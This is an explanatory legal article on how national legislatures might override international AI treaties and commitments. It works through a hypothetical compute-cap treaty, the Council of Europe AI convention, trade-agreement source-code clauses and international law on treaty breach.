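# National legislatures overriding international AI norms and treaty commitments

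## What it means for a legislature to override an international rule

A legislature overrides an international rule when it passes a statute that requires or permits something the state's international commitments forbid, or forbids something they require. Tax lawyers have argued about this for decades, calling it "treaty override", and it has also come up in sanctions policy. The problem has mostly not arisen yet for advanced AI, because governments have issued many declarations on AI but concluded few binding treaties. But any state that negotiates a serious limit on AI will want to know whether the other side's legislature can override it.

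In a hypothetical case, states A and B are home to most developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They agree that no developer will train a model with more than a stated amount of computation (a compute cap), that inspectors may visit data centres, and that either state may leave on 12 months' notice. Both states complete the formalities and the agreement takes effect. Two years later, after an election in B, the new majority in its legislature passes an Act permitting larger training runs "notwithstanding any international agreement". B has not given notice that it will leave. These terms are plausible, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also combines a training cap, inspections and 12 months' notice.

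Now a developer in B announces a run above the cap, and somebody sues in B's courts to stop it. If B's constitution lets a clear statute prevail over an earlier treaty, the judge applies the Act and the run goes ahead. But A has not released B from the treaty. When A complains, all that matters is what B promised, and B promised A that the run would not happen. B has therefore breached the treaty even though the judge applied B's law correctly.

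The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, adopted this separation as a general principle in its articles on state responsibility. International law alone determines whether a state's act is internationally wrongful, even if the state's own law allowed or compelled the act. Conversely, an act can be unlawful under domestic law without breaching a treaty, as the International Court of Justice said in *Elettronica Sicula S.p.A. (ELSI)* (1989). The United States had accused Italy of breaching a commercial treaty after a local authority requisitioned an American-owned plant. The judges called compliance with domestic law and compliance with a treaty "different questions" and found no breach by Italy.

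The United States once faced a situation close to B's. In the 1960s the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, which covered its chrome. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which barred the President from blocking imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the US was importing the same material from a communist one. (Russia had supplied 60 per cent of American metallurgical chromite in 1970.) Members of Congress, Zimbabwean exiles and others sued, in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972). They conceded that Congress can override treaty obligations, but argued that the UN Charter was a special case which Congress could escape only by leaving the organisation. The court saw no evidence for that reading. According to the notes to *Diggs v. Shultz*, the amendment begins "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", which is very nearly B's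 wording. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which brought the suit, acknowledges in its account, *Diggs v. Schultz*, that the suit did not reverse the amendment. Meanwhile the Security Council had declared that legislation of this kind was contrary to states' obligations. Both positions stood until March 1977, when Congress restored the embargo. The case is a good legal parallel to the compute cap, but a weaker guide to the consequences, because Congress could close the chrome trade again, whereas repealing B's Act would not undo a training run that a developer had already finished.

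### Treaties, signatures and domestic law

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or with an international organisation, that is binding in international law. A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the 1984 Joint Declaration of the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong as an example of a declaration that is a treaty, and the 1992 Rio Declaration as one whose makers wanted only to state aspirations. An international statement that its makers do not intend to be legally binding, such as the Rio Declaration, is a political commitment. A legislature can override a political commitment too. If A and B had put the cap in a non-binding joint communiqué, B's Act would still contradict it and A might still retaliate, for example by lifting its own cap, but A could not accuse B of breaking international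 law.

Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, and it usually follows signature. The interval is meant to give a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that has signed subject to ratification has not yet accepted the treaty's obligations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that such a state must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Some treaties bind a state on signature alone. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not be in force, since many agreements take effect only once a fixed number of states have consented.

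A ratified treaty's effect within a state depends on the state's constitution. In a dualist system, the treaty changes domestic law only once the legislature has enacted it, while in a monist system it is part of domestic law without a further statute.

Suppose B is dualist. Ratification binds B towards A, but it puts no duty on a developer in B until the legislature passes implementing legislation, a statute that gives the state's international obligations domestic effect. An American example is *22 U.S.C. § 287C*, reproduced by OpenJurist, which empowers the President to apply sanctions that the Security Council has decided on. B's courts would then be enforcing a cap in an ordinary Act, which the legislature can usually amend. The tax scholar Klaus Vogel (2021) describes the United Kingdom in these terms in *The Domestic Law Perspective*. If Parliament contradicts a treaty, the executive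 that concluded it has to resolve the conflict, perhaps by renegotiating with the treaty partner.

Suppose instead that B is monist. Its judges can apply the cap directly, at least if the treaty's wording is precise enough. Whether the new Act prevails then depends on how B ranks treaties against statutes. If they rank equally, courts generally apply the more recent one (the later-in-time rule). If the treaty ranks higher, B's judges may have to set the Act aside, in which case the developer loses in B's courts.

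The two labels are therefore a limited guide to whether a later statute can override a treaty. American courts can apply some treaties without implementing legislation, but Vogel points out that the Supreme Court lets a later federal statute prevail over them domestically. Conversely, Kal Raustiala compared six members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and found that some protect the legislation that implements a treaty from being overturned by later statutes. For B, the useful question is which rule its courts would apply to this Act.

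The "notwithstanding" clause prevents courts from interpreting B's Act to fit within the compute cap. Under the principle of consistent interpretation, courts in many countries read a statute so that it does not breach an international obligation, where its words allow. Without the clause, if the Act had merely told a ministry to license "large" training runs, a judge could have read "large" as "large, up to the cap". Vogel gives a related maxim for tax treaties, that a later general law does not displace an earlier special one unless the legislature meant it to. This maxim fits the compute cap less well, because a tax treaty makes an exception for cross-border cases within a broader tax code, while the cap and B's Act govern the same developers.

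Scholars dispute whether a legislature ought to have this power. Vogel argues that a parliament which approved a treaty before ratification breaks its word when it later legislates against it, even if an election has intervened, because the approval came from the institution and not from its members at the time. He excepts action on grounds that the treaty itself provides, such as termination. One objection is that the same reasoning would apply to any earlier vote, yet nobody thinks a parliament breaks its word by repealing a statute. The disagreement seems to be about whether a treaty is different because it is a promise to another state, which a statute usually is not.

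### What does not count as an override

Several other events can leave A facing larger training runs in B, or look from a distance like the same thing.

| Event | Version in the hypothetical | What B owes A |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative override | B's legislature permits runs above the cap while the treaty binds B. | Full compliance |
| Refusal to ratify | B's executive signs, but the legislature withholds the approval that ratification needs. | No compliance with the cap; at most, good-faith restraint after signature |
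| Lawful withdrawal | B gives notice, keeps to the cap for 12 months, and then permits larger runs. | Full compliance until the 12 months end |
| Breach by the executive | A ministry in B licenses a run above the cap, although B's own statute forbids it. | Full compliance |
| Failure to implement | B ratifies, but its legislature never passes the Act that would bind developers. | Full compliance |
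| Federal displacement of state or provincial law | B's federal legislature voids a province's own, lower compute cap. | Full compliance with the treaty cap, which the federal statute leaves alone |

A state that is withdrawing from a treaty still overrides it if its legislature permits what the treaty forbids before the notice period ends. The notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it will leave and the end of its obligations. It varies by treaty, and Scher and colleagues cite 90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention and one year for the Outer Space Treaty. With a one-year period, if B gives notice in January and its Act permits larger runs from March, B overrides the treaty for the remaining ten months, even if it then leaves properly.

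When the executive breaches an international rule, domestic courts may be able to stop it. If the ministry licenses a forbidden run, a challenger can rely on B's statute, and B's courts may be able to cancel the licence. After an override, the challenger can no longer rely on the statute because it now supports the developer.

Failure to implement a rule is the closest case to an override. In both, the legislature is at fault and developers are left free, but failure to implement leaves a gap in the law, while an override enacts a contrary rule. Failure to implement can itself be a breach. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty that obliges states to enact a uniform law. A state breaches it by not enacting the law, and the other parties need not show any damage. When a legislature overrides a treaty, the timing of the breach depends on what the state promised. If it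 promised to keep a statutory cap on training runs, the new Act is a breach on the day it takes effect. If it promised only that no run would exceed the cap, the breach arguably comes with the first such run, and until then the other party can complain only of a threatened breach. Negotiators who want any breach to be early and visible should therefore ask for a duty to legislate as well as a duty to achieve a result.

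The federal case causes the most confusion because people also speak of a national legislature "overriding" state or provincial AI laws. That is a conflict between two levels of domestic law, and usually no other country has a claim. It concerns A if B was relying on provincial statutes to enforce the treaty cap, because a federal statute that voided them without a replacement would be a failure to implement the treaty.

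### The forms an override takes

B's Act is the plainest form of override because it openly contradicts the international rule. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Tax Treaty Override* (1989) addresses this kind, urging members to consult promptly over conflicts and to avoid legislation "intended to have effects in clear contradiction" to treaty obligations. The Recommendation is only a political commitment, though the tax treaties it is meant to protect are binding. Its wording also leaves a careful legislature much room to depart from a treaty less openly.

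A legislature can also override a rule less openly, by banning spending. B's legislature leaves the cap and the inspection clause in place but writes into the budget that no public money may be spent on receiving foreign inspectors. If the officials who must admit and escort the inspectors have no funds, the inspectors cannot get in. B cannot defend itself by saying that it only failed to act, because the International Law Commission treats omissions and actions alike when deciding whether a state has breached an obligation.

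A restriction can also be in the details of the implementing legislation. The legislature passes the Act that the treaty calls for, and B's government can truthfully announce that it has implemented the agreement. But the Act may define "data centre" to exclude any site with a defence contract, or a late clause may let a minister refuse an inspection on security grounds. If the treaty contains no such exception, the Act allows conduct that the treaty prohibits. This form is harder for A to spot, and harder to protest without seeming to quarrel over drafting.

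The remaining form, a national rule stricter than the international one, is usually not an override. Suppose B's legislature sets a domestic cap at half the treaty's level. A developer that obeys B's law also obeys the treaty, so A has no grounds for complaint. International limits of this sort set only a maximum, and a state may set its own limit as far below it as it likes.

A national law that is stricter than a treaty can still breach it if the treaty also gives the other side a right to something. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court, ruled on Germany's refusal to let the steamship Wimbledon through the Kiel Canal. Germany pleaded its neutrality orders, which were stricter about such traffic than the Treaty of Versailles. As the International Law Commission recounts, the court held that a national neutrality order could not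 prevail over the treaty, which guaranteed passage. An AI agreement could easily contain such rights. The article *Treaty-Following AI* discusses bargains in which the leading states promise to share AI's benefits with others. If B had promised A's researchers the use of its data centres for runs below the cap, a B statute closing those data centres to foreigners would be stricter than the treaty and would breach it. So would a strict new secrecy law that kept A's inspectors out.

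## The international AI rules that a legislature could override today

No treaty in force contains a limit like the compute cap that A and B agreed on. So far, states have made AI commitments in a human rights convention that has not yet taken effect, some clauses in trade agreements, and a growing number of declarations and leaders' understandings. A legislature could contradict any of these, usually without breaching a binding obligation. The main exception is the trade agreements, which limit what a regulator may demand from developers, so a strict audit law is the most likely to breach them.

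### The Council of Europe convention

The first treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The treaty's full title is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, and the organisation opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three Council member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. For example, if the fifth ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

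The EU was the first to ratify the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five needed for entry into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. The convention therefore still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), listed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force. The Council of Europe (2026) had also counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June. Some web pages wrongly say the convention entered into force in 2025.

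The convention's provisions therefore bind nobody yet. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed it, but China has not. If a signatory's legislature passed a contradictory law now, the state would owe the other signatories only the good-faith restraint that comes with signing, and it could end even that duty by making clear that it did not intend to ratify. The EU is in much the same position until enough others join the convention. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, and governments that signed have improved their reputations without having to change their laws. Where ratification needs the legislature's approval, a legislature that dislikes the convention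 can leave it unratified, which is easier than overriding it.

Once in force, the convention would still leave legislatures a lot of discretion. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Administrative measures and even non-binding guidance can be enough, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which helps in understanding the text but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. A parliament could therefore repeal its AI statute without breaching the convention, provided that other measures still met the obligation.

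Some duties are firmer. A party must have measures for identifying and mitigating AI risks (Article 16), so a statute that forbade all AI risk assessment would breach that duty. It also needs an independent oversight mechanism with enough powers and resources to do its work (Article 26), which a budget that left the oversight body without staff would violate. Several articles refer to a party's domestic law, but according to the explanatory report, these references are not exemptions.

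The convention is looser for private companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but Article 3(1)(b) gives each party a choice about all other private actors. The party can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks, and it must declare which. Norway declared that it would apply the principles, as did the EU, which will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures, which can be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Vladislava Stoyanova links the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to its negotiation within the Council.

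This choice matters for overrides because a party may amend its declaration at any time. Suppose Norway ratifies and its parliament later exempts private AI companies from the principles. The exemption would breach the convention while Norway's declaration stands. But Norway could amend the declaration first, set up a voluntary scheme, and then pass the same law without a breach. It would still have to address the risks from those companies in some way, and its other human rights treaties would still bind it.

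Article 33 contains the only reservation the convention allows. It lets a federal state take on the obligations in line with its own division of powers. The convention then binds the central government, which must inform the constituent states about provisions within their jurisdiction and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified with this reservation, a state legislature could probably pass a contrary law on a matter within its own powers without putting the country in breach.

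A party can also leave quickly. Its notice takes effect after three to four months, depending on the day of the month it arrives, whereas A and B agreed on 12 months. If a party stays and overrides the convention instead, the convention gives the other parties no court to go to. Article 29 only requires the parties in a dispute to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

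Little of this applies to frontier development. The explanatory report says the convention is not intended to regulate AI technologies "as such", and the convention does not limit computation or capabilities or require models to be licensed. Article 3 also excludes most of what a frontier developer does before release, because it exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" unless they are tested in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as these activities comply with other international law.

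If this convention were the only treaty between A and B, B's Act permitting larger training runs would not breach it, because training an unreleased model is research and development. The convention could apply before release if, for example, the developer tested the model on real people's private accounts. It does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether a model qualifies once the developer's own staff rely on it. According to the explanatory report, a released system should in principle comply with the convention in its design and development too, so a party could not ignore the training stage indefinitely. But even then, the duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the size of a training run does not in itself violate any of them.

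Article 16(4) of the convention requires a party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI where it considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article covers only uses of AI and leaves the judgement to the party, so a legislature that considered a moratorium and rejected it would have complied.

The duty most relevant to frontier AI may be a modest one in Article 25(2), which applies despite the research exclusion. It requires the parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate", including on risks that have arisen in research. If a legislature banned officials from telling foreign governments about dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model, the ban could breach this article. The state could reasonably answer that sharing was not appropriate or that the matter concerned national security.

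### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Several trade agreements already in force restrict demands for source code, the human-readable text of a program. Governments agreed to these clauses to stop each other from demanding companies' trade secrets as a condition of market access. A frontier developer's source code includes the programs it uses to train and run its models, so the clauses could hinder a national audit law.

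Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a person or company from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Regulators and courts may still require access for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

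Suppose Canada's Parliament bars anyone from selling access to a frontier model in Canada unless they give a regulator the training code every year for routine review. An American developer objects, and the US government takes up its case. Canada would argue that each yearly review is a specific examination of one named model. The United States would answer that "specific" has to exclude something, and that the article was meant to prevent demands addressed to every developer, whether or not anything looks wrong. Both readings are arguable, and no panel under the agreement appears to have ruled on which is correct.

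If Canada lost that argument, it could invoke the agreement's general exceptions, which cover measures necessary to protect human life or health. It could also invoke the security exception, which covers measures that a party itself considers necessary for its essential security interests. A law against AI-assisted bioweapons would have a better chance under either than a law against misleading advertising.

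The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific states that the United Kingdom joined in 2024, has a narrower prohibition in Article 14.17. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to is probably mass-market software, but an unreleased model is hard to describe that way. The article lacks the USMCA's express exception for regulators, so an audit law that fell under the prohibition would have to rely on the agreement's general and security exceptions. The United States is not a party, so the clause does not protect software that American companies own.

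The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom goes furthest. Article 207 forbids either side from requiring access to source code owned by a person of the other side, whether or not access is a condition of sale. It makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities, and regulators that protect the public safety of "users online". If the UK demanded a French developer's code because its chatbot had harmed British users, the last exception would fit. It fits less well if Parliament is worried that an unreleased model might escape its developer's control, since such a model has no users online. The UK would then need to rely on the agreement's general or security exceptions. The EU might not object strongly, because its own AI Act lets authorities ask for source code in some cases.

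A legislature can avoid most of these problems by asking for something other than source code. A regulator can learn a lot about a frontier model by testing it or reading the developer's safety reports, and it could check a compute cap by counting chips. It is harder to say whether a model's weights count as source code. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Nobody writes them, so on a literal reading they are not source code. A developer would reply that weights do for a model what code does for an ordinary program, and might add that the USMCA also protects algorithms, which it defines as sequences of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

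Although the clauses are narrow, a legislature has more reason to worry about them than about the convention. All three agreements let panels or tribunals rule on complaints, and a state that wins can suspend trade benefits if the loser does not comply. The US government has treated such clauses as a constraint on Congress. In October 2023 it withdrew support for a similar rule in talks on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted to leave room for the domestic debate on regulating technology companies.

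B's Act would not conflict with any of these clauses because it only lifts restrictions on developers. A treaty with inspections might conflict with them if inspectors needed to read source code. A and B should therefore state in their treaty that it prevails over their trade agreements.

### Declarations, principles and understandings

Most agreements between governments specifically about frontier AI are political. The Bletchley Declaration, endorsed by the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, at a summit in Britain in November 2023, acknowledges that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories resolved to work together to identify the risks but accepted that their policies might differ. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists Bletchley among the "political declarations" that inspired the convention's negotiators. Later summits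 in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced similar statements, and in Seoul ministers adopted the aim of identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. The United States and the UK declined to sign the Paris statement.

It is quite hard to write a statute that contradicts these texts. A law permitting training runs of any size is consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, which sets no limit. A law forbidding a national AI safety institute to work with foreign ones would go against the promise to cooperate, but the only consequences would be political.

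The G20 has since endorsed principles that lean towards less regulation. Its ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. They also adopted a broader statement that covers AI standards and intellectual property, among other subjects, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, that the principles are non-binding and that every member endorsed them, including China and Russia. By her account, they urge governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI and to weigh what is lost by delaying useful products. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles for formal adoption in December 2026, which would give them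 more political weight but would not make them a treaty.

A legislature would contradict these principles by regulating. In November 2026, the American broadcaster VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. If Congress did so and set up an agency to enforce the ban, it would depart from principles that the US government itself proposed. Other G20 members might still have little basis to object. According to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*, the principles recommend existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" and new regulation for matters that those rules cannot address. Congress could plausibly say that no existing sector's rules cover the training of frontier models.

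The United States and China have also begun to make arrangements with each other. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by mid-November the channel was not yet operational and the two governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

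Neither arrangement appears to be a treaty. Congress could stop both without mentioning them, for instance by barring public spending on AI talks with China, or by making it a crime for officials to describe an American model's failures to a foreign government. China might well respond by sending no warnings of its own. The loss could be greater than the arrangements' legal status suggests, because a warning about an AI system that is already causing damage is useful even if no one had a duty to send it.

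The most recent understanding is also the hardest to define. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the rule in two different ways. He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

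The difference would matter if Congress authorised a missile defence system that fires without waiting for a human. Such a law would contradict the first version but arguably not the second, because shooting down an incoming missile is not launching a major operation. Because there is no agreed text, China could not show which version Trump had accepted.

An oral promise can sometimes bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat. But the minister had made a note of his words, and Norway did not deny them. The Shenzhen understanding is known from one side's account in a television interview, which is weak evidence of what the two leaders said and even weaker evidence that they meant to be legally bound. By contrast, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November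 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House recorded the agreement in a written summary of the meeting.

The Trump administration has also made commitments with partner countries. On 15 November 2026, VOA reported, the State Department announced that the United States and nine other countries, including the UK, Japan and India, had signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. They pledged to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The declaration appears to be a political commitment. It affects who can obtain the hardware for frontier training but does not address what they may do with it. A statute that stopped customs officers from investigating chip smuggling would contradict it.

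In the table, only the three trade agreements fully bind their parties at present.

| Instrument | Binding? | Content on frontier development | Effect of a contrary statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Not yet; one of five ratifications | No limits on training; excludes most research before release | At most a failure of good-faith restraint now; a breach once in force, if the state is a party |
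| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Yes | None directly; restricts demands for source code | Breach if an audit law makes code access a condition of sale and no exception applies |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Yes | None directly; covers mass-market software only | Similar to the USMCA, but unlikely for unreleased models |
| EU–UK agreement, Article 207 | Yes | None directly; restricts code demands even without a link to sale | Breach unless an exception applies, such as the one for users' online safety |
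| AI summit declarations | No | Acknowledge severe risks; promise cooperation | Political cost only |
| Carolina Principles | No | No specific limit; advise against new AI regulators | Political cost only, mainly for stricter laws |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Apparently not | Talks on risks and a means of warning; no limits | No breach, but a funding or secrecy law could stop both |
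| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | Apparently not; no written text | None on training; human involvement in military decisions | Political cost, with room to dispute what they agreed |
| San Francisco Declaration | Apparently not | None on training; cooperation against theft and smuggling | Political cost among the ten signatories |

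## What an override changes in international law

Under most existing AI instruments, B's Act would have no legal consequences abroad. But under a binding compute cap, two sets of rules would apply between A and B. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) governs how states make, perform and leave treaties. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) cover what a state owes after it breaches an obligation.

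United Nations records list 119 parties to the Vienna Convention, including China. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts much of it as customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. The LegaCarta treaty database entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* also describes the convention as a codification of custom. The Commission's articles are not a treaty, though international courts often apply them. Most of these rules are defaults, so A and B could have specified the consequences of a breach in their treaty.

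### Why the statute does not excuse B

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires B to perform the treaty "in good faith", and Article 27 bars it from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform. France lost such a dispute with Switzerland. Treaties of 1815 and 1816 had kept French customs posts back from the border around Geneva, but France moved them up to it in 1923. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1932 that France had to pull them back. The court added, in a passage the International Law Commission quotes, that France could not rely on "her own legislation" to limit its international obligations.

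The Act is attributable to B even if B's government opposed it and had no power to stop an independent legislature, because the Commission attributes the conduct of every state organ, including the legislature, to the state. The same applies to provinces. In the *Pellat* case (1929), a French-Mexican claims commission held that a federal state is responsible for the acts of its member states even where its constitution gives the central government no control over them. A provincial statute that shut inspectors out of local data centres would therefore put B in breach, unless the treaty has a federal clause like the one in the Council of Europe convention.

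B is responsible for what its own organs did about a private developer's training run, such as permitting it or failing to stop it, but the run is not in itself an act of B. As the International Law Commission notes, duties to prevent an event usually require a state only to take all reasonable measures. If the cap is a duty of that kind, B might escape responsibility when a developer exceeds it in secret, but it could hardly do so if its legislature had permitted the run.

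Article 46 is the one exception to Article 27. It lets a state deny that it validly consented to a treaty if its consent violated a domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. The rule must be of fundamental importance, and the violation must be manifest, meaning "objectively evident" to any state acting normally and in good faith. The exception concerns how B joined the treaty, so a later statute about training runs cannot trigger it. B's new majority would have to argue, for example, that the last president ratified the treaty without a vote that the constitution requires.

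Nigeria made a similar argument about a maritime boundary that its head of state had agreed with Cameroon in 1975, allegedly without the approval of the ruling military council. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 2002, saying that states have no general duty to follow each other's constitutional law and may normally assume that a head of state can bind the country. Article 45 is a further problem for B. A state loses this argument once its conduct shows that it has accepted the treaty, and B has applied the cap for two years.

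A legislature that acts before the treaty takes effect has more freedom. The duty of good faith that a state owes after signature comes from Article 18, which forbids only acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. This standard is hard to breach. If B's legislature merely kept the existing law, which allows runs of any size, the treaty would be worth as much as before. A law that subsidised a rush of giant runs before the cap began would be easier to challenge, because the models the treaty was meant to prevent would already exist when it took effect. But if B had only signed, it could end the duty with a letter saying it would not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court.

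### When the breach occurs

If state B passes a statute contrary to its treaty with state A, the date of any breach matters because A may itself act unlawfully if it responds too early. That date depends on what B promised, and the International Law Commission sets no general rule for when a contrary statute becomes a breach. Even if the statute conflicts with the treaty on its face, passing it may not be a breach if B can still apply it in a way that respects the treaty.

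Suppose B's Act only lets a ministry license larger runs. The ministry can still refuse every application above the cap, so the Act alone probably doesn't breach B's commitment unless B promised to keep a statutory ban. If the Act abolishes licences altogether, officials can no longer block runs by refusing them, but A may still have to wait before it can claim a breach.

The International Court of Justice had to decide when a treaty breach occurred in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began works to divert the river, which its treaty with Hungary did not allow, and in October 1992 it dammed the river. The Court dated the breach to the damming, because Czechoslovakia could have abandoned the works until then. Hungary had declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, partly because of these works, and the Court held that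 Hungary had acted prematurely.

By that reasoning, buying chips and building a data centre for an oversized run are only preparation, and so is the early part of the run. A developer that plans to use three times the permitted computation at a steady rate over 90 days reaches the cap on day 30, and could stop on day 29 without exceeding it. A would have good reason for alarm on day 1, but if the treaty only forbids exceeding the cap, A could not yet show a breach.

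Suppose instead that the Act orders officials to refuse inspectors. No official can obey both this Act and the treaty, so A has a better case for dating the breach to enactment, particularly if B promised inspectors a legal right of entry. If B promised only to admit them on request, a cautious tribunal might find no breach until the first refusal, since the legislature could repeal the Act before anyone asked. A can settle the matter by requesting an inspection the day after enactment. It can also start any dispute procedure in the treaty before a refusal, because a legal dispute can exist before the Act is enforced. The International Court of Justice held this in 1988 when it considered an American statute against the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN.

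A could argue that even the permissive Act does damage on the day it passes, because other governments stop trusting the cap. A World Trade Organization panel accepted similar reasoning in 1999. An American statute allowed trade officials to declare another country in violation of WTO rules before the WTO's own procedures had finished. The panel thought that the threat alone could deter the traders the rules were meant to protect, so the statute's wording was a breach on its face. It cleared the United States because the administration had formally committed not to use the power that way.

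The WTO comparison holds only if the AI treaty also protects confidence in the parties' laws. A and B could state this in the treaty, which would help A to challenge the Act at once. B's executive might then try to cure the breach by formally undertaking to refuse all licences above the cap, but that would work only if the Act left it the power to refuse them.

The treaty's wording also affects how long a breach lasts. The International Law Commission gives keeping an incompatible law in effect as an example of a continuing breach, so if the Act itself violates the treaty, B stays in breach until it repeals the Act. If the violation is an oversized training run, the model remains after training ends, but a breach does not continue merely because its effects do. The Commission discusses a duty to stop certain information from being published, which may lose its whole point once the information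 is out. A cap on training is arguably similar, so negotiators who want a continuing duty should also forbid anyone to keep or use a model trained above the cap.

### What A may demand and do

Under the articles on state responsibility, B must end a continuing breach and make full reparation for any harm. If the Act is itself a breach, A can therefore demand its repeal, and in some circumstances a guarantee that B will not repeat the breach. Reparation begins with restoring the earlier situation, unless this is impossible or the burden would be wholly out of proportion to the benefit. If B refused an inspection, it can still let the inspectors in, but a finished training run is harder to undo. B could order the developer to delete the model's weights, but copies might survive and the engineers would still know what they had learned.

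A could claim compensation for losses that restoration does not repair, but it would have to prove, for example, that its developers lost particular contracts because of the run. It could also ask B to acknowledge the breach or apologise.

New Zealand got little more than an acknowledgement when France broke an agreement about the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents had sunk in Auckland in 1985. France had apologised and paid compensation for the sinking. It had also agreed to keep two of the agents on a Pacific island for three years, but it let them leave early. Arbitrators ruled in 1990 that France was still responsible for the breach, but they declined to order the agents' return because the three-year duty had expired. They declared the breach publicly and recommended that France pay two million dollars into a friendship fund. A's claim would likewise survive the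 end of the AI treaty, but a ruling might come after B's developer had been using the model for years. A would get a ruling only if both states had accepted the jurisdiction of a court or tribunal.

A can put more pressure on B by no longer carrying out its own side of the treaty. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other party to suspend or terminate it, in whole or in part. A breach is material if B repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose". The cap is clearly essential. The inspections probably are too, because without them A may be unable to tell whether B is complying.

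It is less clear whether the permissive Act repudiates the treaty before any run takes place. The International Law Commission accepts that a state can repudiate a treaty before performance is due. A would cite the words "notwithstanding any international agreement". B's government could reply that it still admits inspectors and considers itself bound, which a state rejecting a treaty would not normally do.

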